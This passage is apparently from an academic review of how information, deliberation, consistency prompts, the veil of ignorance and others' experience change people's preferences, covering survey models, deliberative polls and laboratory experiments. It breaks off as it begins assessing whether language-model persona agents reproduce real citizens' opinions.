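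Part of this can be tested. In the playground vote, a researcher could randomly assign half the residents to learn all ten facts and practice stating the other side's case until its supporters accept the description. If these residents end up as divided as the rest, misunderstandings of that kind explain little of the disagreement. If they end up closer together, the researcher still has to find out whether they understood each other better or just became reluctant to disagree.

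## Surveys and deliberative polls: how information and discussion move people's opinions

Political scientists estimated what better-informed people would want long before language models existed. Some compare people who know a lot about politics with similar people who know little, and calculate how the public would answer if everyone knew a lot. Others bring citizens together for a few days, give them information and time to talk, and then survey them again. Their results are the most obvious human benchmarks for the information condition and for the part of reflection that people do with others.

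### Calculating an informed public's opinion

Surveys have shown for decades that most voters know little about politics, but it is less clear whether this lack of knowledge changes how they vote. Voters might get by on shortcuts, such as a party label or an endorsement from a group they trust. Samuel Popkin, a political scientist, gave the example of President Gerald Ford, who in 1976 bit into a tamale with the husk still on. In Popkin's view, Mexican Americans could sensibly treat the mistake as a reason to distrust Ford. Even if such shortcuts mislead some people, their errors might cancel out over millions of votes.

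Larry Bartels tested both ideas in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), with surveys taken after the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated how each respondent would have voted if fully informed, using the votes of better-informed people with similar social and demographic characteristics. Political scientists often call such estimates enlightened preferences.

The method starts with a statistical model of opinion. Let $y_i$ be 1 if person $i$ supports a policy or candidate and 0 otherwise, let $x_i$ stand for the person's demographic characteristics, and let $k_i$ be their political knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

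$$\Pr(y_i = 1) = F\left(\alpha + \beta x_i + \gamma k_i + \delta x_i k_i\right),$$

where $F$ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The last term is an interaction, which allows knowledge to have different effects on different kinds of people. After estimating the four coefficients from the survey, the researcher sets $k_i$ to 1 for everyone, leaves $x_i$ as it is, and averages the new predictions:

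$$\text{informed support} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\left(\alpha + \beta x_i + \gamma + \delta x_i\right).$$

Here is an invented example. A region with equal numbers of city and country residents is considering a bus subsidy. For simplicity, suppose $F$ changes nothing, $x_i$ is 1 for city residents and 0 for country residents, and the survey gives

$$\text{support} = 0.50 - 0.20x_i - 0.10k_i + 0.50x_ik_i.$$

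Average knowledge in both places is 0.5.

| Invented example | Support at present knowledge | Support at full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| City residents | 50% | 70% |
| Country residents | 45% | 40% |
| Whole region | 47.5% | 55% |

If its residents were informed, the region would approve a subsidy that it now narrowly rejects. Residents would also be more divided, with a gap of 30 points between city and country instead of 5. The method doesn't force people to converge as they learn more.

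Bartels estimated that a voter's chance of choosing a given candidate differed, on average, by about ten percentage points from what it would have been if the voter had been fully informed. Many of these deviations canceled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels later described voters' actual choices as about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips.

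In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), Scott Althaus applied the same idea to policy questions, using American election surveys from 1988 and 1992. He concluded that opinion surveys often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society, because political knowledge is low on average and some groups have much more of it than others. His book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* develops this into an argument about political equality. If one group knows enough to connect its interests with a policy and another doesn't, a survey can represent the first group's interests better even though it counts every person once.

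This raises the old question of how anyone can tell that people's opinions are at odds with their interests. Althaus (2010) recounts in *The Impact of Information Effects* that Marx and Burke thought an observer could identify a group's interests without asking its members what they prefer. With the statistical method, researchers avoid deciding what is good for bus passengers by letting the better-informed passengers decide. They must assume that the less informed would agree after learning the same things.

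### Whether knowledge makes the difference

People who know a lot about politics differ from other people in many ways besides what they know. In the invented region, the best-informed city residents might take the bus every day and have learned about the subsidy for that reason. Teaching the same facts to someone who drives to work wouldn't make them a bus passenger, but the model would still predict 70% support.

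Jasjeet Sekhon makes this objection to Bartels in detail in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*. Bartels's model includes age, sex, race, education, income, religion, region and a few similar characteristics. Bartels left out party loyalty and ideology because they may themselves result from how much a person knows. Without them, the model has to treat informed and uninformed people as interchangeable whenever their demographics match, which is hard to believe. It also predicts many individual votes badly. When Sekhon re-estimated the model with a method that gives less weight to the worst-predicted cases, the information effects disappeared. They also disappeared when he kept the usual method and added party loyalty, ideology and interactions.

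The second result is harder to interpret than the first. If learning about politics changes people's votes partly by changing which party they identify with, then holding party constant removes a real effect of information along with the spurious ones. A survey taken at a single moment can't show whether the knowledge or the party identification came first.

Sekhon therefore turned to panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once, to estimate how a voter would have voted if she had been better informed. He looked for voters who were alike at the start of a campaign in their party, previous vote and answers to up to several hundred other questions. He then compared those whose level of information changed during the campaign with those whose level didn't. In the United States, the two groups differed in their voting intentions in September but not significantly by November.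 In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference lasted until election day. Sekhon thinks the results differ because a campaign in an established democracy gives inattentive voters enough cues to vote as attentive ones do. He doesn't conclude that either group votes well, since both may make the same mistakes.

This is strong evidence that following one campaign more closely has no large effect on presidential votes. It is weaker evidence about policy opinions, because no one spends months and large sums giving the public cues about, for example, the foreign aid budget. It also provides little evidence about the effects of years of learning.

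Assigning information at random solves the problem of unmeasured differences more directly. In an experiment published in 2001, Martin Gilens gave randomly chosen respondents in a national survey a fact about the crime rate or about how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. These facts changed what respondents wanted the government to do, especially among those who already knew a good deal about politics in general. This suggests that even the best-informed respondents in an ordinary survey lack facts that would change their minds.

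So who receives the information matters, as well as what it is. *Informed or Overwhelmed?* (Panish, 2025) used American panel surveys to separate political information from cognitive ability, measured by verbal ability. People with high ability who consumed more political information had more stable and ideologically consistent opinions, while greater consumption among people with low ability often went with less stable and less consistent opinions. The pattern appeared on relatively technical issues, such as the size of government, where a person may take in talking points from several sides without noticing that they conflict.

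Panish's data are also correlational, and ideologically consistent opinions aren't necessarily well reasoned. Still, the finding casts some doubt on setting $k_i$ to 1 for the whole population, which assumes that information would affect every person as it appears to have affected the best-informed people of the same age, sex and income. If the information would confuse some people instead, the calculation describes a public that both knows more and is better at using what it knows. Many full-information accounts require both, but giving people facts doesn't produce this combination.

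### Deliberative polling

Deliberative polling tries to produce the better conditions instead of calculating their effects. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, developed it as a way to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and opportunity to consider it properly. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the full procedure:

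1. A survey organization recruits a random sample of the population, balanced on known characteristics, and asks its members for their opinions before they see any materials.
2. An advisory committee with opposing views checks a briefing document that presents arguments for and against each proposal.
3. The participants travel to one place, usually for a long weekend. The organizers assign them at random to small groups, each with a moderator, to discuss the proposals.
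4. Each small group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts or politicians who disagree with one another. The groups alternate between their own discussions and these full sessions.
5. The participants complete the original questionnaire again, in confidence. Where possible, a control group answers it at about the same times without the briefing or the discussions.

A deliberative poll is supposed to change people's incentives to learn about an issue. One voter among millions has little practical reason to study a health care bill, since their vote is very unlikely to decide anything. In a group of a dozen, each person's opinion clearly affects the conversation, and the organizers have already found good arguments on both sides.

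Participants in a deliberative poll, unlike jurors, don't have to agree on anything. The organizers compare individual answers before and after, so if people come closer together, it isn't because they had to reach a verdict. South Korea held a poll of this kind in 2017 on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) later tried to reproduce the poll with persona agents in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*.

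The briefing's balance depends on current politics, because it gives arguments for and against only those proposals that candidates or officials are already discussing. An option that no party supports is left out, even if many participants would have liked it. The committee can make sure that supporters of each existing position recognize their own case. This helps prevent a single adviser from choosing all the facts, but it doesn't determine which facts are relevant.

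### America in One Room

The best-documented recent deliberative poll took place in Dallas in September 2019, a few months before the presidential primaries. The research organization NORC recruited 526 registered voters from across the United States, 523 of whom stayed to the end, and a control group of 844. Over four days, groups averaging about 13 people discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in 90-minute sessions. Before and after, participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

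Fishkin and his colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each, at least 15% of Republicans started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Democrats at the other, and most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme group. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' average positions had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*).

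Republican support for the most hardline immigration proposals and Democratic support for the most ambitious redistributive ones changed by as much as 40 percentage points, while the control group's opinions hardly changed. The control group was needed because the researchers had chosen proposals on which people gave extreme answers, and people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time for no particular reason. If that explained the results, the control group's opinions would have changed too.

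To follow the participants over time, the researchers combined the answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). They collected it again ten months later, in July 2020. The averages for the participants were:

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
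| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All five | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The overall change of 0.27 greatly understates how much opinions moved over the weekend of discussion, because shifts in opposite directions offset each other. Participants moved left on four issues and right on the economy, and conservatives tended to move left while liberals moved right.

By the following July, about 70% of the change in opinions on immigration had reversed, as had more than 80% of the change on foreign policy and the economy. Health was the exception, but the pandemic had begun by then and could have affected anyone's views on it. When Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants with the control group over the whole ten months, the weekend seemed to have had no lasting effect on policy opinions.

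Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter much if the purpose is to consult the public. The poll measures what people think while the arguments are fresh, and a government can act on that, whatever the participants think a year later. Memories fade, and these participants went home to their usual friends and news sources during an unusually bitter election campaign. Their reply is a reasonable defense of the poll as a source of advice, but a less convincing defense of the idea that participants found out what they really wanted. If they had, one would expect more of them to keep wanting it. We can't tell from the scores alone whether people had forgotten the arguments or had thought of better ones.

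The weekend did have a lasting effect on voting. A year later, participants differed from the control group in how they intended to vote, and afterwards in how they had voted. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement, so the weekend changed how people took part in politics for longer than it changed their views on particular policies. Stanford FSI's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* reports that the effects were greatest among moderates and people without college degrees. In July 2024, the same laboratory held America in One Room: The Youth Vote with over 400 young voters. Alice Siu, in *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, used two follow-up surveys to study whether the effects last in people who have no voting habits yet.

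### Reading and talking

The Dallas deliberative poll combines several idealization conditions. Participants read a briefing, question experts, hear from strangers whose lives differ from theirs, explain their own views aloud, and spend four days away from their normal routine. To find out which of these conditions change people's minds, researchers have to give different people different parts of the treatment.

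Fishkin and colleagues cite two deliberative polls, from 2010 and 2020, in which people who received only information showed little or no change of opinion and little sign of having deliberated. They add that facts alone may backfire in a partisan setting by making people hold their existing views more firmly, although later experiments have seldom found this.

Gilens's respondents changed their minds after simply being told a fact, which seems to conflict with these results. The difference may come from the material they received. A single surprising figure about foreign aid pushes most people in the same direction. A balanced briefing contains good points for both sides, so its effects can cancel out within each reader as well as across the sample. A booklet is also much easier to ignore than a sentence in the middle of a survey question.

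Thinking up reasons on one's own doesn't seem to do much either. In a British survey experiment, Jack Blumenau had some respondents give reasons before stating their opinions on six political issues, while others just gave their opinions. He found that having to give reasons did very little to make people's opinions more consistent, more stable or less polarized, although political theorists have long hoped it would.

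Together, these studies suggest that discussion with other people has an effect that reading a document or briefly thinking alone does not. But the amount of thinking differed as well as the kind, since writing down a few reasons takes minutes and the weekend took days. A fairer test would give some people four days with the briefing and the experts but no discussion with other participants.

### When discussion makes people more extreme

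When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they tend to move further in that direction, a result known as group polarization. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in two Colorado cities. They had small groups of residents from liberal Boulder, and separate groups from conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and opinions within the groups became more alike.

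Psychologists usually give two explanations for why discussion makes like-minded groups more extreme. The first is that people who lean the same way mostly come up with arguments for that side, so each member hears new reasons for what they already believed and few against it. This is the same problem as with selected facts, although here nobody chose the arguments to be one-sided. The second is that members compare themselves with one another. Someone in Boulder who wants to be seen as a good liberal may move further left after finding that the others are more liberal than they expected.

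People also go along with groups that are plainly wrong. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. About a third of the participants' answers followed the actors. Far fewer did when participants wrote their answers privately.

Deliberative polls have features that address each of these problems. Random assignment puts people of both parties in most groups. The briefing supplies arguments that a group might not think of, and a moderator keeps a few people from dominating the discussion. Researchers have since tried using AI systems as moderators. Confidential questionnaires remove the need to agree in public. Fishkin and colleagues contrast their results with the literature that would have predicted greater polarization, and the results from Dallas are good evidence that discussion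 doesn't always have that effect. The mixture of people and arguments is more likely than confidentiality to have made the difference, since the Colorado participants also gave their final opinions anonymously.

However, in a mixed group, conformity would reduce polarization. After three days with a dozen likable strangers, a person might soften their views, perhaps sincerely, just to be less at odds with them. The Dallas results offer some evidence that people did more than move toward the middle of their own group. If they had only done that, the average opinion of the whole sample would have stayed about the same. Instead, it moved by more than a point on immigration, by a point on foreign policy, and in the opposite direction on the economy. Either the arguments themselves persuaded people, or one side was consistently more willing to give way than the other.

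Comparing the small groups could help to separate these possibilities. Dallas had about 40 of them, so some must have started with nearly the same average opinion on a proposal. If those groups ended up far apart, the outcome depended on who happened to be in each group, which is path dependence. If they ended up close together, it depended more on the briefing and experts they all shared.

### From a population to a person

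Even a perfect estimate of an informed public's opinion wouldn't show what any particular person would want if informed, because the statistical method assigns the same informed preference to everyone with the same demographic characteristics. Dave, the loner who doesn't realize what good company cats are, could learn from it how well-informed men of his age and income feel about cats, which might be useful advice even though it wouldn't establish what he would want.

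A deliberative poll follows individuals, but each of them goes through only one weekend of discussion. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 50 to 60 out of 100 participants. Ten people may have changed their minds, or 35 opponents may have become supporters while 25 supporters became opponents. Comparing each person's answers before and after distinguishes these cases, but it can't show which of the 35 would have switched anyway, or would not have switched in a different group. Comparing participants with a control group shows only the average effect of taking part.

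Both methods also stop far short of full information. In Bartels's surveys, interviewers rated each person's knowledge on a five-point scale, so a "fully informed" voter was someone like the people they rated highest. In Dallas, being informed meant having had the chance to read one set of briefing materials and question some experts. Sekhon points out that nobody can estimate the result of an election in which *everyone* was well informed, because candidates, journalists and activists would all behave differently if they faced such voters. A poll of 526 people avoids this difficulty by leaving the rest of the country as it was. It measures how a sample of the public, in today's political world, responds to some additional information and a good deal of conversation. Researchers can check a simulation against that response, including which people changed their minds.

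## Laboratory studies of people revising inconsistent, partial or badly imagined preferences

A deliberative poll lasts for days and changes many things about its participants at once. Psychologists and economists have tested other conditions one at a time, usually within an hour or two. They point out to participants that their choices conflict, have them choose without knowing their own position, make them stop and think, or tell them how much another person liked something they are about to try. The cause of a change is easier to identify in these studies than in a deliberative poll, but participants often care less about the preferences involved.

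### Two rules of consistent choice

Economists express consistency as a set of rules called axioms. The simplest, transitivity, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. The vacationer whose preferences among three cities ran in a circle broke this rule.

The independence axiom is about risk. Suppose you prefer lottery $p$ to lottery $q$. Now someone tells you that you will play the lottery you pick only with probability $\lambda$, and will otherwise play a third lottery, $r$, whichever you picked. According to the axiom, you should still pick $p$:

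$$p \succ q \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda p + (1-\lambda)r \;\succ\; \lambda q + (1-\lambda)r.$$

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known problem for this axiom. You draw one of a hundred numbered tickets and choose between a safer and a riskier option in each of two problems.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
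| Problem 1, riskier | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Problem 2, safer | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Problem 2, riskier | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each problem, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you choose, so by the axiom only the first eleven tickets should matter. Their payoffs are identical in the two problems, so anyone who takes the safer option in one should take it in the other. Many people instead take the certain million in Problem 1 and the riskier option in Problem 2. They can explain that drawing ticket 1 after turning down a certain million would be very hard to live with, whereas in Problem 2 they would probably have won nothing anyway.

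The American statistician Leonard Savage had based his theory of rational choice on a close relative of this axiom. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden report in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage went against his own theory when he first met Allais's problem, then convinced himself that he had made an error. Allais thought there was no error. Making people consistent brings them closer to what they want by their own standards if Savage was right, but it can take away a preference they have good reason to keep if Allais was right.

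### Arguing with people about independence

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 ordinary people make hypothetical choices in a version of Allais's problem. Those who broke Savage's axiom then read an argument for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When they chose again, the most common pattern of choices still broke the axiom.

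Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people, who chose for real money. At first, 60 of them broke the axiom. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of those 60 changed their choices to obey it. But of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's argument, so the number of people breaking it rose from 60 to 61.

This resembles the invented example with two advisers, in which individuals shifted a lot but the average shift was zero. Someone who ran only the half of the experiment with Savage's argument would have reported that most people give up their violations when they reflect on them. However, each group read the argument against its own position, so the comparison isn't randomized.

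The direction of the violations did change. At the start, people broke the axiom about equally often in each of the two possible directions. By the end, 50 people broke it in Allais's direction and only 11 in the reverse direction, for which nobody has a good argument. The arguments seem to have helped people drop inconsistencies they had no reason for and keep, or adopt, the one they could defend.

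### Letting people choose the rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to confront people with their own standards, rather than with an experimenter's arguments as in the experiments above. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw six axioms as diagrams of colored circles. For each axiom, they decided whether to let the rule choose between lotteries for them or to choose themselves, knowing that the decision could affect their pay. They also saw the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that picks C over A for anyone who prefers A to B and B to C. On average, about 85% accepted an axiom and about 10% accepted its opposite.

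The participants then made 33 choices the experimenters had picked to provoke violations. Accepting a rule made people no more likely to follow it. Finally, the experimenters showed participants each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither. In the table, the first column of figures gives percentages of participants and the others give percentages of conflicts.

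| Rule | Accepted the rule | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 11% | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Opposite of independence | 14% | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |

Across all six axioms, people changed their choices in 47% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. The evidence for this is strong for transitivity, since nobody changed a choice to fit its opposite, but much weaker for independence. In a follow-up with 500 people online, participants changed their choices to fit independence as often as to fit its opposite (31% of conflicts in each case).

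Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original data, accounting for some people and some axioms contributing many more conflicts than others. People revised toward the axiom significantly more than toward its opposite in only two of the six cases, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence says that someone who picks tea from tea, coffee and juice should also pick tea when the juice has run out. In a new experiment with 451 people, Bayle and colleagues confirmed the result for independence, but the difference was much smaller. People corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. About half of these participants had accepted the opposite rule, which suggests that many either didn't follow the diagrams or agreed to whatever they saw.

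In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) say explicitly that they want to approximate idealized preferences, and cite Railton and Smith among the philosophers who give such preferences authority. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement, then showed them pairs of answers that should match according to an axiom. The students could say whether it made sense to choose the same in both cases or differently, and could then revise their answers. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them came back and repeated the procedure. These returning students committed 22.4% of the possible inconsistencies at the start and 8.4% at the end of the second session. Their intransitivities fell from 38.1% to 5.3% of those possible.

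Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in the students' average attitude to risk as their choices became more consistent, though the estimates are noisy. If the procedure had been steering people toward one kind of investment, that average should have moved. The final figures are less useful for checking whether the changes lasted, because they come after a second round of prompting.

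But students broke one of the axioms as often at the end as at the beginning. This axiom says that a choice shouldn't depend on outcomes that could have happened earlier but didn't. Like the person who would hate to draw ticket 1, the students seem to have cared about those outcomes.

### Why the designs disagree

The studies disagree partly because they test different axioms. People mostly treat circular preferences as a mistake once they see them, but they are divided about independence. Bayle and colleagues suggest that independence is also harder to understand because it involves lotteries mixed with other lotteries, so some people who keep a violation may not see it. It is therefore unclear whether Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 47% of conflicts unchanged because they rejected the axiom in those cases, didn't understand it, or were tired of the questions. Benjamin and colleagues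 reduced this problem by breaking independence into six simpler rules.

Pressure from the experimenter could explain some of the revisions. Students who are shown two of their answers side by side and asked whether they make sense together may infer that they don't. Benjamin and colleagues checked for a general tendency to change answers when asked by offering students the same opportunity when their answers already agreed. Students changed those answers 1.9% of the time, compared with 46% when the answers conflicted. This rules out mere compliance as the explanation, but students may still have revised their answers out of embarrassment at being caught in a contradiction.

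Nielsen and Rehbeck argue that their participants were in effect taking advice from themselves, since they had accepted the rule before anyone mentioned a violation. Their online data leave some doubt about this. Participants took a test of whether people check an intuitive but wrong first answer. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom about twice as often as they dropped the axiom, while those with above-average scores did the two about equally often. If people revised because they had come to understand the axiom better, one might expect the high scorers to favor it more. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the correlation is hard to interpret.

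Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design favored the axioms, because nonsensical opposites may make an axiom look better than it is and an abstract diagram doesn't show why anyone would want to break it. They also objected that only people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it could revise. In their experiment, with 237 people in Bonn, they left out the opposites, called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule, and let all participants revise any of their answers. The lotteries showed which outcomes would occur together, so that participants could see what they might come to regret.

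Acceptance fell to 68% for transitivity, and to 40% for the rule that a preference between two options should not change when an outcome they share changes, as it does between Allais's two problems. About 70% of the violations that could be clearly interpreted were intentional, meaning that the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. The other 30% were mistakes that the person corrected. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes even for transitivity.

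The choice of lotteries probably matters a great deal. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests of transitivity, one option was plainly better, so most violations would have been due to inattention. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that gave people a reason to violate the axioms. Both results can be right if people correct circular preferences that came from carelessness and defend those they had a reason for. A test of the consistency condition, whether on people or on a language model's own choices, therefore needs to give the subject a real opportunity to say that a contradiction doesn't bother them, as well as a chance to remove it.

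### Choosing without knowing your position

The veil of ignorance is a procedure for meeting the impartiality condition. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. In Harsanyi's version, they assume they have an equal chance of ending up in each place.

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants that used the equal-chances version. In one classic dilemma, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a sixth person off a footbridge into its path. Some participants first considered what they would want if they were equally likely to be any of the six, in which case pushing gives them a five in six chance of surviving. They then answered the ordinary question, which doesn't ask them to imagine being one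 of the six. They were more willing to accept pushing than participants who hadn't done the exercise. The exercise had similar effects on a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars, and a choice between making a real donation to a more effective or a less effective charity. Huang and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations, including that thinking about probabilities or other people's perspectives was enough to produce the effect.

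Nobody in the footbridge case finds out afterwards which of the six people they are, so the case can't show whether people stick to an impartial choice that goes against their own interests. A case from the pandemic comes closer. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked Americans whether a hospital that was short of ventilators should favor younger patients. Older participants opposed this, but came to favor it after thinking about which policy they would want if they didn't know whether they were younger or older. The first study had 414 participants and a replication had 1,276. The older participants knew their real age, though none of them was giving up an actual ventilator.

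*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct test, which concerns principles for artificial intelligence. Google DeepMind (2023) presents the veil as a way to select such principles when people share no single set of values. In five studies, 2,508 participants chose how an AI assistant should help a group whose members started with unequal advantages. The assistant could either raise the group's total output or give priority to whoever was worst off. Participants who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst off more often than those who did. They were also more likely to explain their choice in terms of fairness, and their attitudes to risk didn't adequately account for that choice.

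In a later round, everyone knew how the assistant would affect them, and some now had a selfish reason to change their minds. Those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice than the comparison group. That group had also made an initial choice, so a general wish to appear consistent doesn't easily explain the difference. This tests endorsement better than asking people whether they liked the procedure, because some of them had something to lose by keeping the choice it led them to.

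In both lines of research, much also depends on how the experimenter sets up the veil. In Huang and colleagues' dilemmas, people behind it favored the greater number, and in Weidinger and colleagues' game they favored the worst off over the greater total. The options differed, so these results don't contradict each other, but they show that not knowing one's position doesn't by itself determine which principle people choose. The description of the positions can matter as much as the options. Suppose someone described the footbridge case as a conflict between two parties, the one and the five, and gave participants an even chance of being in either. Pushing would no longer improve their odds of survival. This description and the original both hide who the participant is, and a path-dependence check would compare the answers to each.

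### Time to think

In moral philosophy, reflection usually means something like the habits of professional philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether those habits protect people from influences they would regard as irrelevant. They gave philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem in different orders. They also used a scenario about a disease that will kill 600 people unless somebody acts, where the same program can be described as saving 200 lives or as letting 400 die.

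The order and the wording both substantially affected the philosophers' answers, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than the comparison group. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other variants of the case and other ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce either effect. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, later experiments have confirmed that order affects expert judgments.

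An order effect is the simplest form of path dependence, and it would be strange for anyone to endorse it. A philosopher who learned that they had condemned an act partly because of the case they read before it would be unlikely to offer that as a reason. But a pause in a questionnaire allows only a little reflection. Years of professional work on a question might do more to reduce the effect, even if the philosophers' general training seems not to have helped.

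Reflection has had clearer effects where people had something new to think about. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy courses to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article on their topic and discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. In campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

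The students changed what they bought for lunch, so in some sense they endorsed their new opinion. But they had read an article in favor of vegetarianism, and a good defense of eating meat might have moved them the other way. The experiment also can't separate the effect of reflection from that of the arguments and the other students. The veil of ignorance experiment has a similar limit, because it changed people's answers to the footbridge case by giving them a particular question to think about first. Together with Blumenau's finding that writing down reasons had little effect on people's political opinions, this suggests that extra time alone changes little, and that whoever supplies the material for reflection has a large influence on the conclusions people reach.

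### Other people's experience

Researchers can test the acquaintance condition by comparing people's forecasts with how they actually felt. In an experiment reported in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009), female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. According to *Time*, some women saw a photograph and a short profile with details such as the man's age, height, hometown, and favorite movie and food, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100.

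The women who saw only a stranger's rating made more accurate predictions. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation from their peers, had the same result. The speed-dating result comes from only 25 people, but according to the follow-up work's grant report on Grantome, the researchers replicated the findings in a Korean sample. They also found that ratings from strangers were as useful as ratings from friends, although people expected friends to be better guides.

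A vivid and accurate description therefore doesn't necessarily help people predict what an experience will be like for them. The profile and photograph were accurate and gave the women plenty to imagine, but the women predicted less well from them than from a single number. If a researcher has a language model describe life in another city, a rich description doesn't establish that readers now know what living there would be like. The researcher would have to check whether reading it improves their forecasts, and a summary of what recent arrivals reported might help readers more.

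The right guidance can help people imagine outcomes more accurately. People tend to overestimate how unhappy a disability or chronic illness would make them, partly because they picture the loss and not the years of getting used to it. Walsh and Ayton (2009) report that exercises drawing attention to adaptation reduced this error.

A rating probably doesn't provide the acquaintance that Firth and Lewis had in mind. A woman who predicts that she will enjoy a date at 70 out of 100 because someone else did has a good forecast, but no better idea of what the date will be like. The forecast is probably enough for choosing between two dates. In Sobel's harder cases, it may be possible to evaluate a life only by living it, and it isn't clear that someone else's rating could replace the experience, or that the number would mean the same thing to both people.

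The method also depends on people having similar tastes. Most students react in roughly similar ways to five minutes with the same man, but a licorice lover's rating is a poor guide for someone who hates licorice. With only one informant, the forecast depends on who that informant is. Averaging many ratings would reduce this path dependence, but the average would predict what a typical person would enjoy rather than what this particular person would.

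Both the participants and independent judges believed that the profile would produce better predictions than the other person's rating, but the rating was more accurate. Researchers who relied only on what people endorsed beforehand would therefore have chosen the less accurate procedure.

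## Simulated people: do models predict what better-informed people would want?

Deliberative polls and laboratory experiments are slow and expensive, while a persona agent can read a briefing in seconds. If agents changed their minds as the people they represent would, researchers could try out most of the idealization conditions on a simulated public. To check whether they do, researchers have rebuilt two real deliberative polls with persona agents.

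### Opinions before any discussion

Jang and colleagues, who rebuilt the South Korean poll on the Shin-Kori reactors, first checked whether agents start out with the opinions of the people they represent. They used 640 profiles of fictional Koreans, each with a short life story, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Six language models played each person and chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. The real answers came from two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. The table shows four of the questions for OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the model the researchers used most.

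| Position | Real Koreans who chose it | Personas that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment before growing the economy | 68% | 90% |
| Enforce environmental law before relying on voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% |
| Promote flexible work for parents before raising parental leave pay | 61% | 100% |
| Support families through tax benefits before cash | 56% | 11% |

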